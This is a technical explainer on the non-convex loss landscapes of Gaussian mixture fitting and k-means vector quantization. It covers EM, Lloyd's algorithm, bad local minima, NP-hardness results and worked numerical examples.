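# Why fitting Gaussian mixtures and quantization codebooks is non-convex, and why gradient training can still find good solutions

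## What are mixture fitting and vector quantization, and how are they trained?

Mixture fitting and vector quantization both summarise a large set of data points with a small set of positions, called *centres*. Each data point is a list of d numbers, such as four measurements of a flower or the pixel values of an image, and the centres lie in the same d-dimensional space. Both problems are essentially about placing k centres well.

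Mixture fitting assumes that the data came from several groups, which may overlap. In a Gaussian mixture, each of the m groups, or *components*, is a bell-shaped cloud of points around a mean. The statistician sees the points but not which component each came from, and tries to estimate the means. Vector quantization instead compresses the data by replacing each point with the nearest of k centres, which together form a *codebook*. With 256 centres, one byte is enough to identify a point's centre, however many coordinates the point has. Statisticians call the same problem k-means clustering.

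### The two losses

Training needs a loss, a number that is lower when the centres fit better. Write the data points as $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the centres as $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$. The simplest Gaussian mixture gives every centre the same weight and the same round cloud, with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction, no correlation between directions). Its density at a point x is

$$p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k (2\pi)^{-d/2}\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_j\|^2\right).$$

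The *negative log-likelihood* is low when this density is high where the data are:

$$L(\mu)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log p(x_i).$$

Fixing the variance keeps the likelihood finite. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the likelihood can become infinite if the variances are fitted too. This happens when a component's centre sits exactly on one data point and its variance shrinks to zero.

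Vector quantization uses the *distortion*, the average squared distance from a data point to its nearest centre:

$$D(\mu)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min_j\|x_i-\mu_j\|^2.$$

Much of the theory replaces the average over N samples with an expectation over the distribution that produced them. The result is the *population loss*, which has no sampling error.

The two losses look unrelated, but the distortion is a limiting case of the likelihood loss. Give the fitted clouds variance $\tau^2$ instead of 1, and let $\tau$ shrink. For one data point, the likelihood loss contains the logarithm of a sum of k terms $\exp(-\|x-\mu_j\|^2/2\tau^2)$. The largest term belongs to the nearest centre, so the sum is at least that term and at most k times it. Take the logarithm, multiply by $-2\tau^2$, and the result lies between the nearest squared distance minus $2\tau^2\log k$ and the nearest squared distance itself.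 Averaging over the data gives

$$D(\mu)-2\tau^2\log k\;\le\;2\tau^2\left(L_\tau(\mu)-c_\tau\right)\;\le\;D(\mu),$$

where $c_\tau=\tfrac d2\log(2\pi\tau^2)+\log k$ does not depend on the centres. As $\tau$ goes to zero the rescaled likelihood loss becomes the distortion.

Recent work has made this old limit precise. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, prove the bound for every placement of the centres. The gap is largest when all the centres coincide and exponentially small where every data point has a clear nearest centre. Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, show that the best centres for the likelihood loss converge to the best centres for the distortion, provided each loss has a single best solution up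 to relabelling. Felix Arredondo and colleagues also find that, at small enough variance, the likelihood loss has a local minimum near every k-means solution, good or bad, that has no empty cluster and no data point tied between two centres.

### Responsibilities and the gradient

The *responsibility* of centre j for a point x is the probability, under the fitted mixture, that x came from centre j:

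$$r_j(x)=\frac{\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_j\|^2)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_\ell\|^2)}.$$

The k responsibilities for a point add up to 1. Each point is shared among all the centres, mostly the near ones, which is called soft assignment. As the fitted variance shrinks toward 0, the nearest centre's share goes to 1 and the rest go to 0, which is the hard assignment of k-means.

Responsibilities turn up as soon as one differentiates the loss. For one data point, write $e_j=\tfrac12\|x-\mu_j\|^2$, so that the loss is $-\log\sum_j\exp(-e_j)$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $e_j$ is exactly $r_j(x)$. The derivative of $e_j$ with respect to $\mu_j$ is $\mu_j-x$. Multiply the two and average over the data:

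$$\nabla_{\mu_j}L=\mathbb E\left[r_j(X)\,(\mu_j-X)\right].$$

Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, derive this formula for the population loss, and it holds for a finite sample with the expectation read as an average. It is easier to use in another form. Let $R_j=\mathbb E[r_j(X)]$ be the average responsibility of centre j, and let $T_j=\mathbb E[r_j(X)X]/R_j$ be the mean of the data weighted by responsibility. Then

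$$\nabla_{\mu_j}L=R_j\,(\mu_j-T_j).$$

The downhill direction for each centre points toward its weighted mean of the data, and the gradient is zero only when every centre is at its own weighted mean.

The distortion has a gradient of the same form, but deriving it takes more care because moving a centre also moves the boundaries between cells (the regions nearest to each centre), so some points change cell. *Convergence of online k-means* (Dasgupta, Mahajan and So, 2022) shows that these points contribute nothing to first order, because a point on a boundary is equally far from both centres. The gradient of half the distortion with respect to $\mu_j$ is $P_j(\mu_j-M_j)$, where $P_j$ is the fraction of the data in cell j and $M_j$ is the mean of the data in that cell.

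### Four update rules

Setting the likelihood gradient to zero gives $\mu_j=T_j$. Nobody can simply solve that equation, since the weighted mean depends on the responsibilities and the responsibilities depend on the centres. *Expectation-maximization*, or EM, iterates it: compute all the responsibilities at the current centres, then move each centre to its weighted mean. From the gradient formula,

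$$\mu_j^{\text{new}}=T_j=\mu_j-\frac1{R_j}\nabla_{\mu_j}L.$$

Each EM update of a centre is therefore a gradient step whose size is one over the centre's average responsibility. The step size is 2 for a centre responsible for half the data and 100 for a centre responsible for one per cent. Xu and Jordan (1995) proved a general version in *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, which also covers mixture weights and covariances and replaces the single step size with a positive-definite matrix.

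EM never raises the loss, and it needs no tuned step size. Each step holds the responsibilities fixed and moves the centres to minimize half the responsibility-weighted sum of squared distances, plus a constant. This function equals the true loss at the current centres and is never below it elsewhere, so minimizing it must lower the true loss or leave it unchanged.

*Gradient EM* takes one gradient step on the simpler function instead of jumping to its bottom. The two functions have the same slope where they touch, so for the centres gradient EM is ordinary gradient descent on L:

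$$\mu_j^{\text{new}}=\mu_j-s\,\nabla_{\mu_j}L,$$

with one step size s for all centres. This is the rule closest to neural-network training. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, argues that any network trained on a loss of this log-of-a-sum form does a kind of EM without ever computing responsibilities as a separate step, because backpropagation produces them. The directions are the same but the paths differ, sometimes by a lot. Felix Arredondo and colleagues ran both rules on two clusters of 270 and 30 points. EM arrived in two iterations. Under a common step suited to the large cluster, the small cluster's centre still had about 89 per cent of its remaining distance to go after each iteration, so closing nine tenths of the gap takes about twenty.

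*Lloyd's algorithm*, the standard k-means procedure, is the hard-assignment version of EM. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the plain average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Moving centre $j$ to this average is a gradient step on half the distortion with step size $1/P_j$. Bottou and Bengio, in *Convergence Properties of the K-Means Algorithms*, identify this as Newton's method, because the distortion is quadratic while the assignments stay fixed, and one step reaches its minimum.

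The *online* update handles one data point at a time. It finds the nearest centre and moves only that one:

$$\mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j+\frac1{n_j}(x-\mu_j),$$

where $n_j$ counts the points assigned to centre j so far, including x. Each centre is then the running mean of every point it has received. On average the move follows the downhill gradient of the distortion, which makes this a form of stochastic gradient descent, though an awkward one, as every centre has its own random step size. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a modified version converges to points of zero gradient, under conditions on the data distribution and on those points. They could not establish that the plain counting rule meets the requirements of their proof.

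### One update by hand

Take four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with centres at 1 and 2 and fitted variance 1.

With hard assignment, Lloyd's algorithm converges in one step on this example. Points 0 and 1 are nearer to the left centre, and 3 and 4 are nearer to the right one, so the algorithm moves the centres to the averages of these pairs, 0.5 and 3.5. This reduces the distortion from 1.5 to 0.25.

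With soft assignment, the left centre's responsibility for a point x is $1/(1+e^{x-1.5})$. For the four points in order, this gives 0.818, 0.622, 0.182 and 0.076, which sum to 1.698. The weighted sum of the positions is 1.473, so the new left centre is 1.473/1.698, or about 0.87. The right centre has the remaining responsibility for each point and moves to 2.84. The negative log-likelihood falls from 2.12 to 1.80.

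A gradient step gives the same answer. The left centre has an average responsibility of 1.698/4 = 0.425 and a gradient of 0.056, so a step of size 1/0.425 moves it down by 0.13, to 0.87.

| Rule | Left centre (from 1) | Right centre (from 2) |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.87 | 2.84 |
| Gradient EM, step size 1 | 0.94 | 2.48 |
| Lloyd's algorithm | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Online update on the point 4, one earlier point per centre | 1.00 | 3.00 |

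Repeated EM steps converge to centres at about 0.56 and 3.44, slightly closer together than Lloyd's, because the other's points still have a small weight in each centre's average. If the fitted variance is 0.1 instead of 1, one EM step from the same start gives 0.498 and 3.49.

### Valleys and passes

All four rules lower the loss, at least on average, and where they end up depends on the shape of the loss. A function is *convex* if the straight line segment joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as with a bowl. If the loss is convex, any point where no small move lowers it has the lowest loss possible.

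A non-convex loss doesn't have that guarantee. A *local minimum* is a point that no small change improves. It may be the lowest point overall (a global minimum), or there may be lower points elsewhere. A *saddle point* also has zero gradient, but the loss rises in some directions from it and falls in others, like a mountain pass. We can usually distinguish the two using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

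Jin and colleagues plot the loss for the smallest interesting case, in which two centres are fitted to two components on a line, with means at −4 and 4. As a function of the two centre positions, the loss has two equally deep minima, at (−4, 4) and (4, −4), which are the same solution with the labels swapped. Between them, at (0, 0), is a saddle point, where the loss rises if both centres move in the same direction and falls if they move apart. The loss is therefore not convex, but it has no local minima worse than these two.

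On real data, the final error can depend heavily on the starting position. Bottou and Bengio fitted six centres to Fisher's iris data, 150 flowers with four measurements each, from twenty random starts per algorithm. The final quantization error (their name for the distortion, up to scale) ranged from 3300 to 5800 across starts. Averaged over starts, the algorithms all came out between 4050 and 4080, so the choice of update rule barely affected the final error.

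### Three meanings of a good solution

A "good" solution can mean one with a low loss, one that recovers the true components, with a centre at each true mean, or a codebook that works well for a later task. People often conflate these three meanings, but a result about one may imply little about the others.

When components overlap, low distortion does not guarantee that the centres recover the true means. For example, if two components with variance 1 both have mean 0, the two centres with the lowest distortion are at about −0.80 and 0.80, the averages of the two halves of the bell curve. By contrast, Chen and Xi prove that with a single true component, the likelihood loss has zero gradient only when every centre is at the true mean.

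Serov and colleagues show that this effect is general. When the noise is large compared with the spread of the true means, the centres that minimise distortion lie far from those means, and more data does not help. In one demonstration, they added noise a million times stronger than the signal to two portrait images and drew ten million samples. EM recovered the portraits, while k-means returned something close to noise. In a companion test on smaller images, they started k-means at the true means and the error still stopped improving as the sample grew, so poor optimisation does not explain the failure. When the components are well separated, the gap between the lowest-distortion centres and the true means is exponentially small, and low distortion is a reasonable proxy for recovering the means.

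A low likelihood loss can also mislead, because the parameters may not have converged. Xu and Jordan describe experiments by Redner and Walker in which EM was run on poorly separated components. The density matched the data within a few iterations, which is enough if only the density is needed, but the parameters were still moving slowly towards their final values.

Usefulness for a later task is the hardest of the three to define. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the purpose of quantization as simplifying data while keeping the meaning that later tasks depend on, and squared distance is only a proxy for that. A speech codebook might achieve low distortion by using most of its centres to represent differences in loudness, which do little to help a system recognise words. The proxy matters most inside neural networks, where a codebook trains together with the surrounding layers using the straight-through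 estimator, which passes gradients across the hard assignment.

Even recovering both centres exactly may not be enough for the later task. At the noise level of the portrait experiment, a bound from Serov and colleagues implies that the best possible rule for deciding which portrait lies behind a given sample is wrong at least 49.95 per cent of the time, so the code assigned to each sample can be little better than chance.

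## Why are these problems non-convex, and how hard can they be?

Swapping two centres changes neither loss, since each depends only on the centres' positions, not their order. This symmetry is enough to make both losses non-convex whenever several centres fit the data better than one.

### Relabelling rules out convexity

Suppose the loss were convex, and take a best set of centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$. Each of its k! relabellings is equally good, and under convexity the average of equally good solutions is at least as good as they are. In that average every centre sits at the same point, the mean $\bar\mu$ of the original centres:

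$$L(\bar\mu,\dots,\bar\mu)\;\le\;\frac1{k!}\sum_{\pi}L(\mu_{\pi(1)},\dots,\mu_{\pi(k)})\;=\;L(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k).$$

But k centres at one point do the work of a single centre. A convex loss would therefore mean that extra centres never help.

For the earlier mixture with component means at −4 and 4, the negative log-likelihood is about 2.11 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when the centres are at the true means. Averaging this solution with its relabelled copy puts both centres at 0. The mean squared distance of the data from 0 is 16 + 1 = 17, so the negative log-likelihood rises to $\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\tfrac{17}2$, or about 9.42. Distortion also rises under this averaging. With just two data points, at −4 and 4, it is 0 when the centres are on the points and 16 when both centres are at 0.

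The argument does not show non-convexity when one centre fits as well as two, as with data from a single Gaussian, but the likelihood loss is still non-convex. If one centre stays at the true mean and the other moves off to infinity, the loss rises and levels off at log 2 (about 0.69) above its minimum, because the first centre still covers the data with half the weight. A convex function cannot level off after it has started to rise. Yet by Chen and Xi's theorem for a single component, this loss has no bad local optima, so non-convexity alone is weak evidence that a loss is hard to minimize.

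### Choosing the assignments

Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, point to a second source of non-convexity besides the symmetry: the distortion is a minimum of quadratic functions. If each data point stays assigned to the same centre, the average squared distance is a convex bowl, lowest when every centre is at the mean of its points. There are $k^N$ of these bowls, one for each way of assigning $N$ points to $k$ centres, and the distortion at any position of the centres is the height of the lowest bowl there. The bottom of one bowl can be a local minimum of the distortion even when another bowl is much deeper.

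Four data points at the corners of a rectangle, 3 wide and 1 high, are enough to create a bad local minimum. With two centres, the best solution groups the left pair and the right pair, for a distortion of 0.25. Grouping the top pair and the bottom pair instead puts the centres at the midpoints of the long sides, and the distortion is 2.25. Each corner is then 1.5 from its own centre and about 1.8 from the other, so a small move of the centres changes no assignment. The centres already minimize the distortion for that assignment, so Lloyd's algorithm leaves them there. For a rectangle of width $w$ and height 1, the bad solution has $w^2$ times the distortion of the good one, and this ratio has no upper limit as the rectangle gets wider.

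Relabelling explains why each of these two solutions appears twice, but not why the top-and-bottom solution exists. A balanced mixture of two identical round Gaussians has the same symmetry but no bad local optima.

The same difficulty appears if one optimises over assignments instead of centres. Pokojovy, Jobe and Lacoste-Julien (2026), in *Lloyd's K-Means Clustering Algorithm Is Frank-Wolfe in Disguise*, let each point divide itself among the centres. Write $w_{ij}$ for the share of point i that goes to centre j, with the shares of each point adding up to 1, and place every centre at its weighted mean. The total squared distance is then

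$$f(w)=\min_{\mu}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\|x_i-\mu_j\|^2.$$

For fixed centres the sum is linear in the shares, and a minimum of linear functions is *concave*, meaning that it curves downward like a dome. A concave function on a region with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners here are the hard partitions, where each point belongs wholly to one centre. Allowing fractional shares therefore cannot lower the best loss, and it doesn't remove the bad corners. On the rectangle, moving in a straight line from the top-and-bottom partition to the left-and-right one first raises the average squared distance from 2.25 to 2.275, a tenth of the way along, before lowering it to 0.25.

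Lloyd's algorithm is an instance of the *Frank-Wolfe* method, a standard way to solve such problems. Frank-Wolfe replaces a function by its tangent plane at the current point and moves toward the place in the allowed region where the plane is lowest. The slope of f with respect to $w_{ij}$ is the squared distance from data point i to centre j, so the plane is lowest when every data point is assigned entirely to its nearest centre. Taking the full step and recomputing the means is one iteration of Lloyd's algorithm. Because f is concave, it never rises above its tangent plane, so the full step lowers f by at least as much as the drop along the plane.

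Pokojovy and colleagues derive a convergence rate from this. After the first t + 1 iterations, the smallest predicted drop so far is at most $h_0/(t+1)$, where $h_0$ is how far the starting loss lies above the global minimum. The bound depends on N, d and k only through $h_0$. Waiting until no assignment changes can still take exponentially many steps in the worst case, as Qian and colleagues note. The bound guarantees that progress per step soon becomes small, but not that the codebook is good. At the rectangle's top-and-bottom partition, for example, the predicted drop is zero, yet the loss is nine times the global minimum.

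### What stays convex

Some parts of the problem are easy. If the centres stay where they are and only the mixture weights $\pi_j$ vary, the likelihood loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sum_{j=1}^k\pi_j\,\varphi(x_i-\mu_j),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The inner sum is linear in the weights and the negative logarithm is convex, so the loss is convex in the weights, and any local optimum is the global one. The same reasoning makes it convex in the mixing measure, the distribution over centre positions that defines a mixture. The centres of a codebook are equally easy to find once someone fixes the assignments. What is hard is finding positions and assignments together.

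### How hard k-means can be

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, including many that have resisted decades of effort. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time). Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Whether finding the lowest distortion is NP-hard depends on which quantities may grow:

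| Number of centres k | Dimension d | Finding the lowest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | Polynomial time, by dynamic programming |
| Fixed | Fixed | Polynomial time, about $N^{kd+1}$ steps |
| 2 | Grows with the data | NP-hard |
| Grows with the data | 2 | NP-hard |

Dasgupta (2008), in *The hardness of k-means clustering*, proved that k-means is NP-hard with two centres. Aloise, Deshpande and colleagues (2009) also proved this, in *NP-Hardness of Euclidean Sum-of-Squares Clustering*, after an earlier published proof turned out to be invalid. Mahajan, Nimbhorkar and Varadarajan (2012), in *The planar k-means problem is NP-hard*, proved NP-hardness for points in the plane. Vattani, in *The hardness of k-means clustering in the plane*, also proved it, and showed that k need only grow like $N^\varepsilon$, for any fixed ε above zero. Karthik and Minzer (2026), in *Almost Optimal Lower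 Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*, report that the $N^{kd+1}$ algorithm in the second row of the table is still the best exact method known. With 256 centres in 16 dimensions, the exponent is 4,097, which makes the algorithm impractical.

In practice, a codebook slightly worse than the best is good enough. For a fixed number of centres k, algorithms exist that come within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest distortion in time roughly proportional to the size of the data, plus a term that grows like 2 to the power k/ε. At a tolerance of ten per cent (ε = 0.1), k/ε is 20 for two centres and 2,560 for 256. Karthik and Minzer prove that this exponential growth is close to unavoidable when k is somewhat larger than 1/ε, assuming that a standard logic problem takes nearly exponential time. *Local Search for Clustering in Almost-linear Time* (2025) lists similar approximation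 schemes that work for any number of centres when the dimension is fixed.

When both k and d may grow, even close approximation is NP-hard. *The Hardness of Approximation of Euclidean k-means* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) gave the first proof, which turns a graph into a data set. Each edge becomes a point with a 1 in the coordinates of its two endpoints and 0 elsewhere. A cluster of q edges that all meet at one vertex has a total squared distance of q − 1, the lowest possible for q edges. So if k vertices touch all E edges of the graph, k centres achieve a total of E − k. If touching every edge takes noticeably more than k vertices, the total is noticeably higher. The proof uses graphs without triangles, because the three edges of a triangle have the same total as three edges that meet at one vertex. From a good enough clustering, we could therefore estimate how many vertices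 are needed to touch every edge, which is NP-hard to determine even approximately.

That first theorem did not specify its constant. *Johnson Coverage Hypothesis* (Cohen-Addad, Karthik and Lee, 2021) raised it to 1.06 by a randomised reduction, and to 1.36 if their conjecture about a covering problem is true. *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means* (Anand, Charikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a factor of about 3.69 of the optimum. Nobody knows where between 1.06 and 3.69 the true limit lies.

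### Maximum likelihood, and how it can become infinite

Soft assignment doesn't make the problem easier. Tosh and Dasgupta (2018), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians is NP-hard*, prove NP-hardness for only two fitted Gaussians, when the dimension may grow. Their first theorem covers round Gaussians that share one variance, fitted together with the centres and weights. Its key step is an inequality between the two losses. If $L^*$ and $D^*$ are the lowest possible values, any fit satisfies

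$$\log\frac{D(\mu)}{D^*}\;\le\;\frac{4\log k}{d}+\frac2d\,(L-L^*).$$

A nearly optimal likelihood thus gives centres with nearly optimal distortion, apart from the first term on the right, which comes from soft assignment. To shrink that term, Tosh and Dasgupta append coordinates that are zero for every data point. This doesn't change the distances between points, but the best shared variance for given centres in their construction, D/d, shrinks as d grows, which makes the soft assignments closer to hard ones. With two centres and 1,000 coordinates, the term is below 0.003.

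The result extends to the likelihood loss with variance fixed at 1. The bounds connecting the two losses imply that the centres that minimise the likelihood loss have a distortion within 2 log k of the minimum. Multiplying all the data by a large number makes 2 log k negligible relative to the distortion.

If each Gaussian has its own variance, the problem has no solution without an extra rule. In the collapse mentioned earlier, a centre sits on a data point, and the density there grows like $1/\sigma^d$ as the centre's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. The other centres keep the density at the remaining points above zero, so the loss has no lower bound.

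The four points used earlier, at 0, 1, 3 and 4, illustrate this. With both variances at 1, EM's solution has centres near 0.56 and 3.44 and a loss of about 1.71. A second mixture, also with equal weights, has one component centred at 0 with its own σ and the other centred at the mean of the remaining points with variance 1. It describes the data poorly, and at σ = 1 its loss is higher than EM's. But its loss falls to about 0.47 at σ = 0.001 and to −1.26 at σ = 0.000001, and every further tenfold cut in σ lowers it by another 0.58.

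A shared variance prevents the collapse if there are more distinct data points than centres. At least one point then lies away from every centre, and as $\sigma$ shrinks, its loss grows like $1/\sigma^2$, much faster than the logarithmic gain at the covered points. A minimum allowed variance also prevents the collapse, but Tosh and Dasgupta prove that the problem is still NP-hard with this constraint, again for two Gaussians. Without either constraint, no global optimum exists, so a statistician who wants a sensible fit has to look for a good local one.

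### Hard inputs and clustered data

These theorems concern worst-case data, and the data sets constructed to prove them look nothing like clusters. Dasgupta starts from a logical formula and makes two points for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Almost all pairs of points are at squared distance 1. The squared distance is slightly larger for pairs that appear together in a clause, and larger still, but below 2, for the two points of the same variable. For a formula with 1,000 variables, using the best two centres instead of one reduces the total squared distance by about 0.1%, from about 1,000 to 999, and finding the exact optimum means detecting far smaller differences. For the components at −4 and 4, by contrast, a second centre cuts the distortion from 17 to about 1.

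The graph construction of Awasthi and colleagues is similar. Two edges in the same star-shaped cluster are at squared distance 2, and edges in different clusters are at squared distance 2 or 4. The number of centres also grows in proportion to the number of points, so the average cluster holds a bounded number of points however large the data set is.

Even mild structure in the data improves the guarantees. Anand and colleagues study data where removing one centre raises the lowest achievable distortion by at least a fraction ζ/log N, for some constant ζ > 0. On such data, their algorithm achieves a distortion within a factor of about 2 of the lowest achievable. Stronger results hold for samples from a Gaussian mixture whose components are far enough apart. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (2017) describes a long line of efficient algorithms for such mixtures. Kwon and Caramanis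 (2020), in *EM Algorithm is Sample-Optimal for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, show that $kd/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the parameters to accuracy ε.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves k-means on all inputs, so gradient descent must fail or take very long on some of them. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to succeed on easy data either. The rectangle has two obvious clusters, and a person could check by hand all seven ways of splitting its corners into two groups. Lloyd's algorithm, started near the midpoints of the long sides, still stops at nine times the lowest distortion.

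## Which mixtures have bad local optima, and what do those optima look like?

The rectangle's bad local minimum comes from only four data points. With unlimited data from one or two equally weighted round Gaussians, the likelihood loss has no bad local optima. With three or more components, it can have very bad ones. When the components are far apart, every bad optimum has some centres at the average of several components and multiple other centres on a single component. The results below concern the unlimited-data loss, called the population loss, except where a finite sample is mentioned.

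### One component

Suppose that all the data come from one Gaussian, with mean 0 and identity covariance, and that the fitted mixture has k centres. By the theorem of Chen and Xi mentioned earlier, the likelihood loss then has zero gradient only where every centre is at 0. The proof is short. Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models*, rewrite the zero-gradient condition with Stein's identity, which for a standard Gaussian X and a smooth function g reads $\mathbb E[g(X)X]=\mathbb E[\nabla g(X)]$. Let $M(x)=\sum_\ell r_\ell(x)\mu_\ell$ be the average of the centres, weighted by their responsibilities for x. The gradient of $r_j$ with respect to x is $r_j(\mu_j-M)$, so Stein's identity gives

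$$\mathbb E[r_j(X)X]=\mu_j\,\mathbb E[r_j(X)]-\mathbb E[r_j(X)M(X)].$$

When the gradient is zero, the left side equals $\mu_j\,\mathbb E[r_j(X)]$, so the last term must vanish for every j. Taking its inner product with $\mu_j$ and summing over j gives $\mathbb E\|M(X)\|^2=0$, so M(x) is 0 everywhere. The slope of the fitted log-density at x is M(x) − x, which is now −x, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The fitted mixture is therefore the standard Gaussian. All its centres must then be at 0, because any spread among them would add to the variance.

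So this loss has no saddle points either. In *Toward Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Paramterized Gaussian Mixture Models*, Xu, Fazel and Du (2024) find that gradient EM converges globally in this setting, but sublinearly, meaning that the error does not shrink by a constant factor per step.

The centres with the lowest distortion spread out instead, but in one dimension the solution is still unique. Fleischer proved in 1964 that if the logarithm of the density is strictly concave, as it is for a Gaussian, only one set of k distinct centres has zero gradient. Trushkin and Kieffer extended the result to other error measures in the early 1980s.

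The argument for squared error uses the fact that, for such densities, moving an interval to the right by δ moves the mean of the data inside it by less than δ, because the density in the new position puts relatively more weight near the interval's left end. Suppose that two different solutions existed. With the centres in each ordered from left to right, let δ be the largest amount by which a centre in one solution lies to the right of its counterpart in the other. The cell boundaries are midpoints between neighbouring centres, so no boundary lies more than δ to the right of its counterpart. For the centre that lies exactly δ to the right, the mean of the data in its cell therefore lies less than δ to the right of the mean in its counterpart's cell. But each centre is at the mean of its cell, so the two means must be exactly δ apart, which is a contradiction.

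The result also covers mixtures of two equally weighted components with variance 1 whose means are at most two standard deviations apart. These mixtures have a strictly log-concave density, so a one-dimensional codebook of any size for them has no bad local optima.

In two dimensions, even a log-concave density can have a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Data spread evenly over a rectangle 1.1 wide and 1 high have such a density. The best two centres split the rectangle into left and right halves, with a distortion of 0.109. Splitting it into top and bottom halves gives a distortion of 0.122 and is also a local minimum, and it remains one until the width exceeds about 1.22.

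### Two components

Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) proved in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* that the landscape described earlier for means at −4 and 4 has the same form for any two equally weighted components that share a known covariance. The likelihood loss has zero gradient only at the true means, in either order, and at the saddle point midway between them. This holds however close the components are, provided their means differ.

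The proof also shows that EM reaches the midpoint only if the two starting centres coincide or the line between them is perpendicular to the line through the true means. From every other start, it converges to the true means. A random start meets either condition with probability zero. With a finite sample, the solution EM reaches from a fixed start that meets neither condition converges to the true means as the sample grows. *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (2016), by Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, also proves global convergence for this model, with guarantees for infinite and finite samples.

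Equal weights matter here. If the weights are known but unequal, even two components can produce a bad local optimum.

### Srebro's question

In 2007 the computer scientist Nathan Srebro conjectured that, given unlimited data from a mixture of any number of round, equally weighted Gaussians, every local optimum of the likelihood is a global one. The conjecture is limited to unlimited data because one can arrange a small sample to have as many local optima as one likes. If true, it would have been a strong justification for using EM on large samples.

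Jin and colleagues proved in 2016 that even well-separated mixtures can have arbitrarily bad local optima. For any number of components from three upwards, and any gap C, they constructed such a mixture with a local optimum whose loss is more than C above the minimum.

Their three-component example has means at −R, R and γR on a line, where γ is very large, so two components are near the origin and the third is far to the right. One centre can be at 0, between the pair, with the other two on the third component.

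The loss of this arrangement is easy to work out. Suppose that the nearest centres to a component all lie at one point, a distance δ from its mean, that there are c of them, and that all other centres are too far away to matter. The component's data then have an average loss of

$$\tfrac12(1+\delta^2)-\log c+\log(3\sqrt{2\pi}).$$

At the true means, δ is 0 and c is 1 for every component. In the bad arrangement, the two components of the pair have δ = R and c = 1, which costs each of them an extra R²/2. The third component has δ = 0 and c = 2, which saves it log 2, because two centres bring twice the weight. Averaging over the three components gives the gap, apart from a small correction for the overlap of the pair:

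| Centres | Loss above that of the true means | At R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −R, R and γR (the true means) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, γR and γR | R²/3 − (log 2)/3 | 2.77 nats |
| 0, γR and one centre far from all data | R²/3 | 3.00 nats |

A gap of 2.77 nats means the fitted density at a typical data point is about 16 times too low, and the gap grows without limit as R increases.

Jin and colleagues prove, without computing second derivatives, that there is a local minimum at or near this arrangement. They define a region around the arrangement in which the first centre is left of γR/3 and the other two are right of 2γR/3. Then they compare the loss inside the region with the loss on its boundary.

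If the first centre is on its wall, at γR/3, every centre is far from the pair, and the loss goes to infinity as γ grows. If one of the other two centres is on its wall, at 2γR/3, it is far from all three components and doesn't help fit any of them. This is the case in the last row of the table, so the loss is at least (log 2)/3, or about 0.23, higher than at the arrangement inside the region. Moving a centre to infinity gives no lower loss than leaving it on the wall. The lowest point of the region therefore lies strictly inside it, which makes it a local minimum. It can't be a global minimum, because the true means require two centres on the left.

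Moving one of the two centres on the third component to the pair would lower the loss a great deal, but the gradient barely reflects this. With R = 3 and the third component at 30, a centre at 30 has a responsibility of about $10^{-156}$ for a data point at 3, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic.

The construction for m components spaces m − 1 of them evenly between −R and R and puts the last one far away. In the bad optimum, one centre fits the whole group while the other m − 1 centres all fit the last component. Jin and colleagues also construct mixtures in which random starts usually end at bad points of this kind.

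### The same trap in a codebook

Qian and colleagues give an example for the distortion that one can check by hand. The data lie on a line in three equally large clusters centred at −2, 0 and 2, each spread evenly over an interval of half-width r. A good solution puts one centre in the middle of each cluster and has a distortion of r²/3. The bad solution has two centres on the left cluster, at −2 − r/2 and −2 + r/2, and the third at 1, between the other two clusters.

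Most of the bad solution's distortion comes from the two clusters that share a centre. They contain two thirds of the data, at a distance of about 1 from that centre, so they contribute about 2/3. The exact total is 2/3 + r²/4. For r = 0.1 the distortion is 0.669, about 200 times the optimum of 0.0033, and this ratio grows like 2/r² as the clusters narrow.

This solution is a local minimum whenever r is below 0.4. The boundary between the centres at −2 + r/2 and 1 is their midpoint, −0.5 + r/4, and the middle cluster begins at −r. If r is below 0.4, the boundary falls in the empty space between the left and middle clusters, so a small move of the centres changes no assignment, as with the rectangle. The centre at 1 can therefore be checked separately from the other two. It is at the mean of its points, so moving it only raises the distortion. The other two centres are already at the best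 positions for quantizing the left cluster, which is evenly spread.

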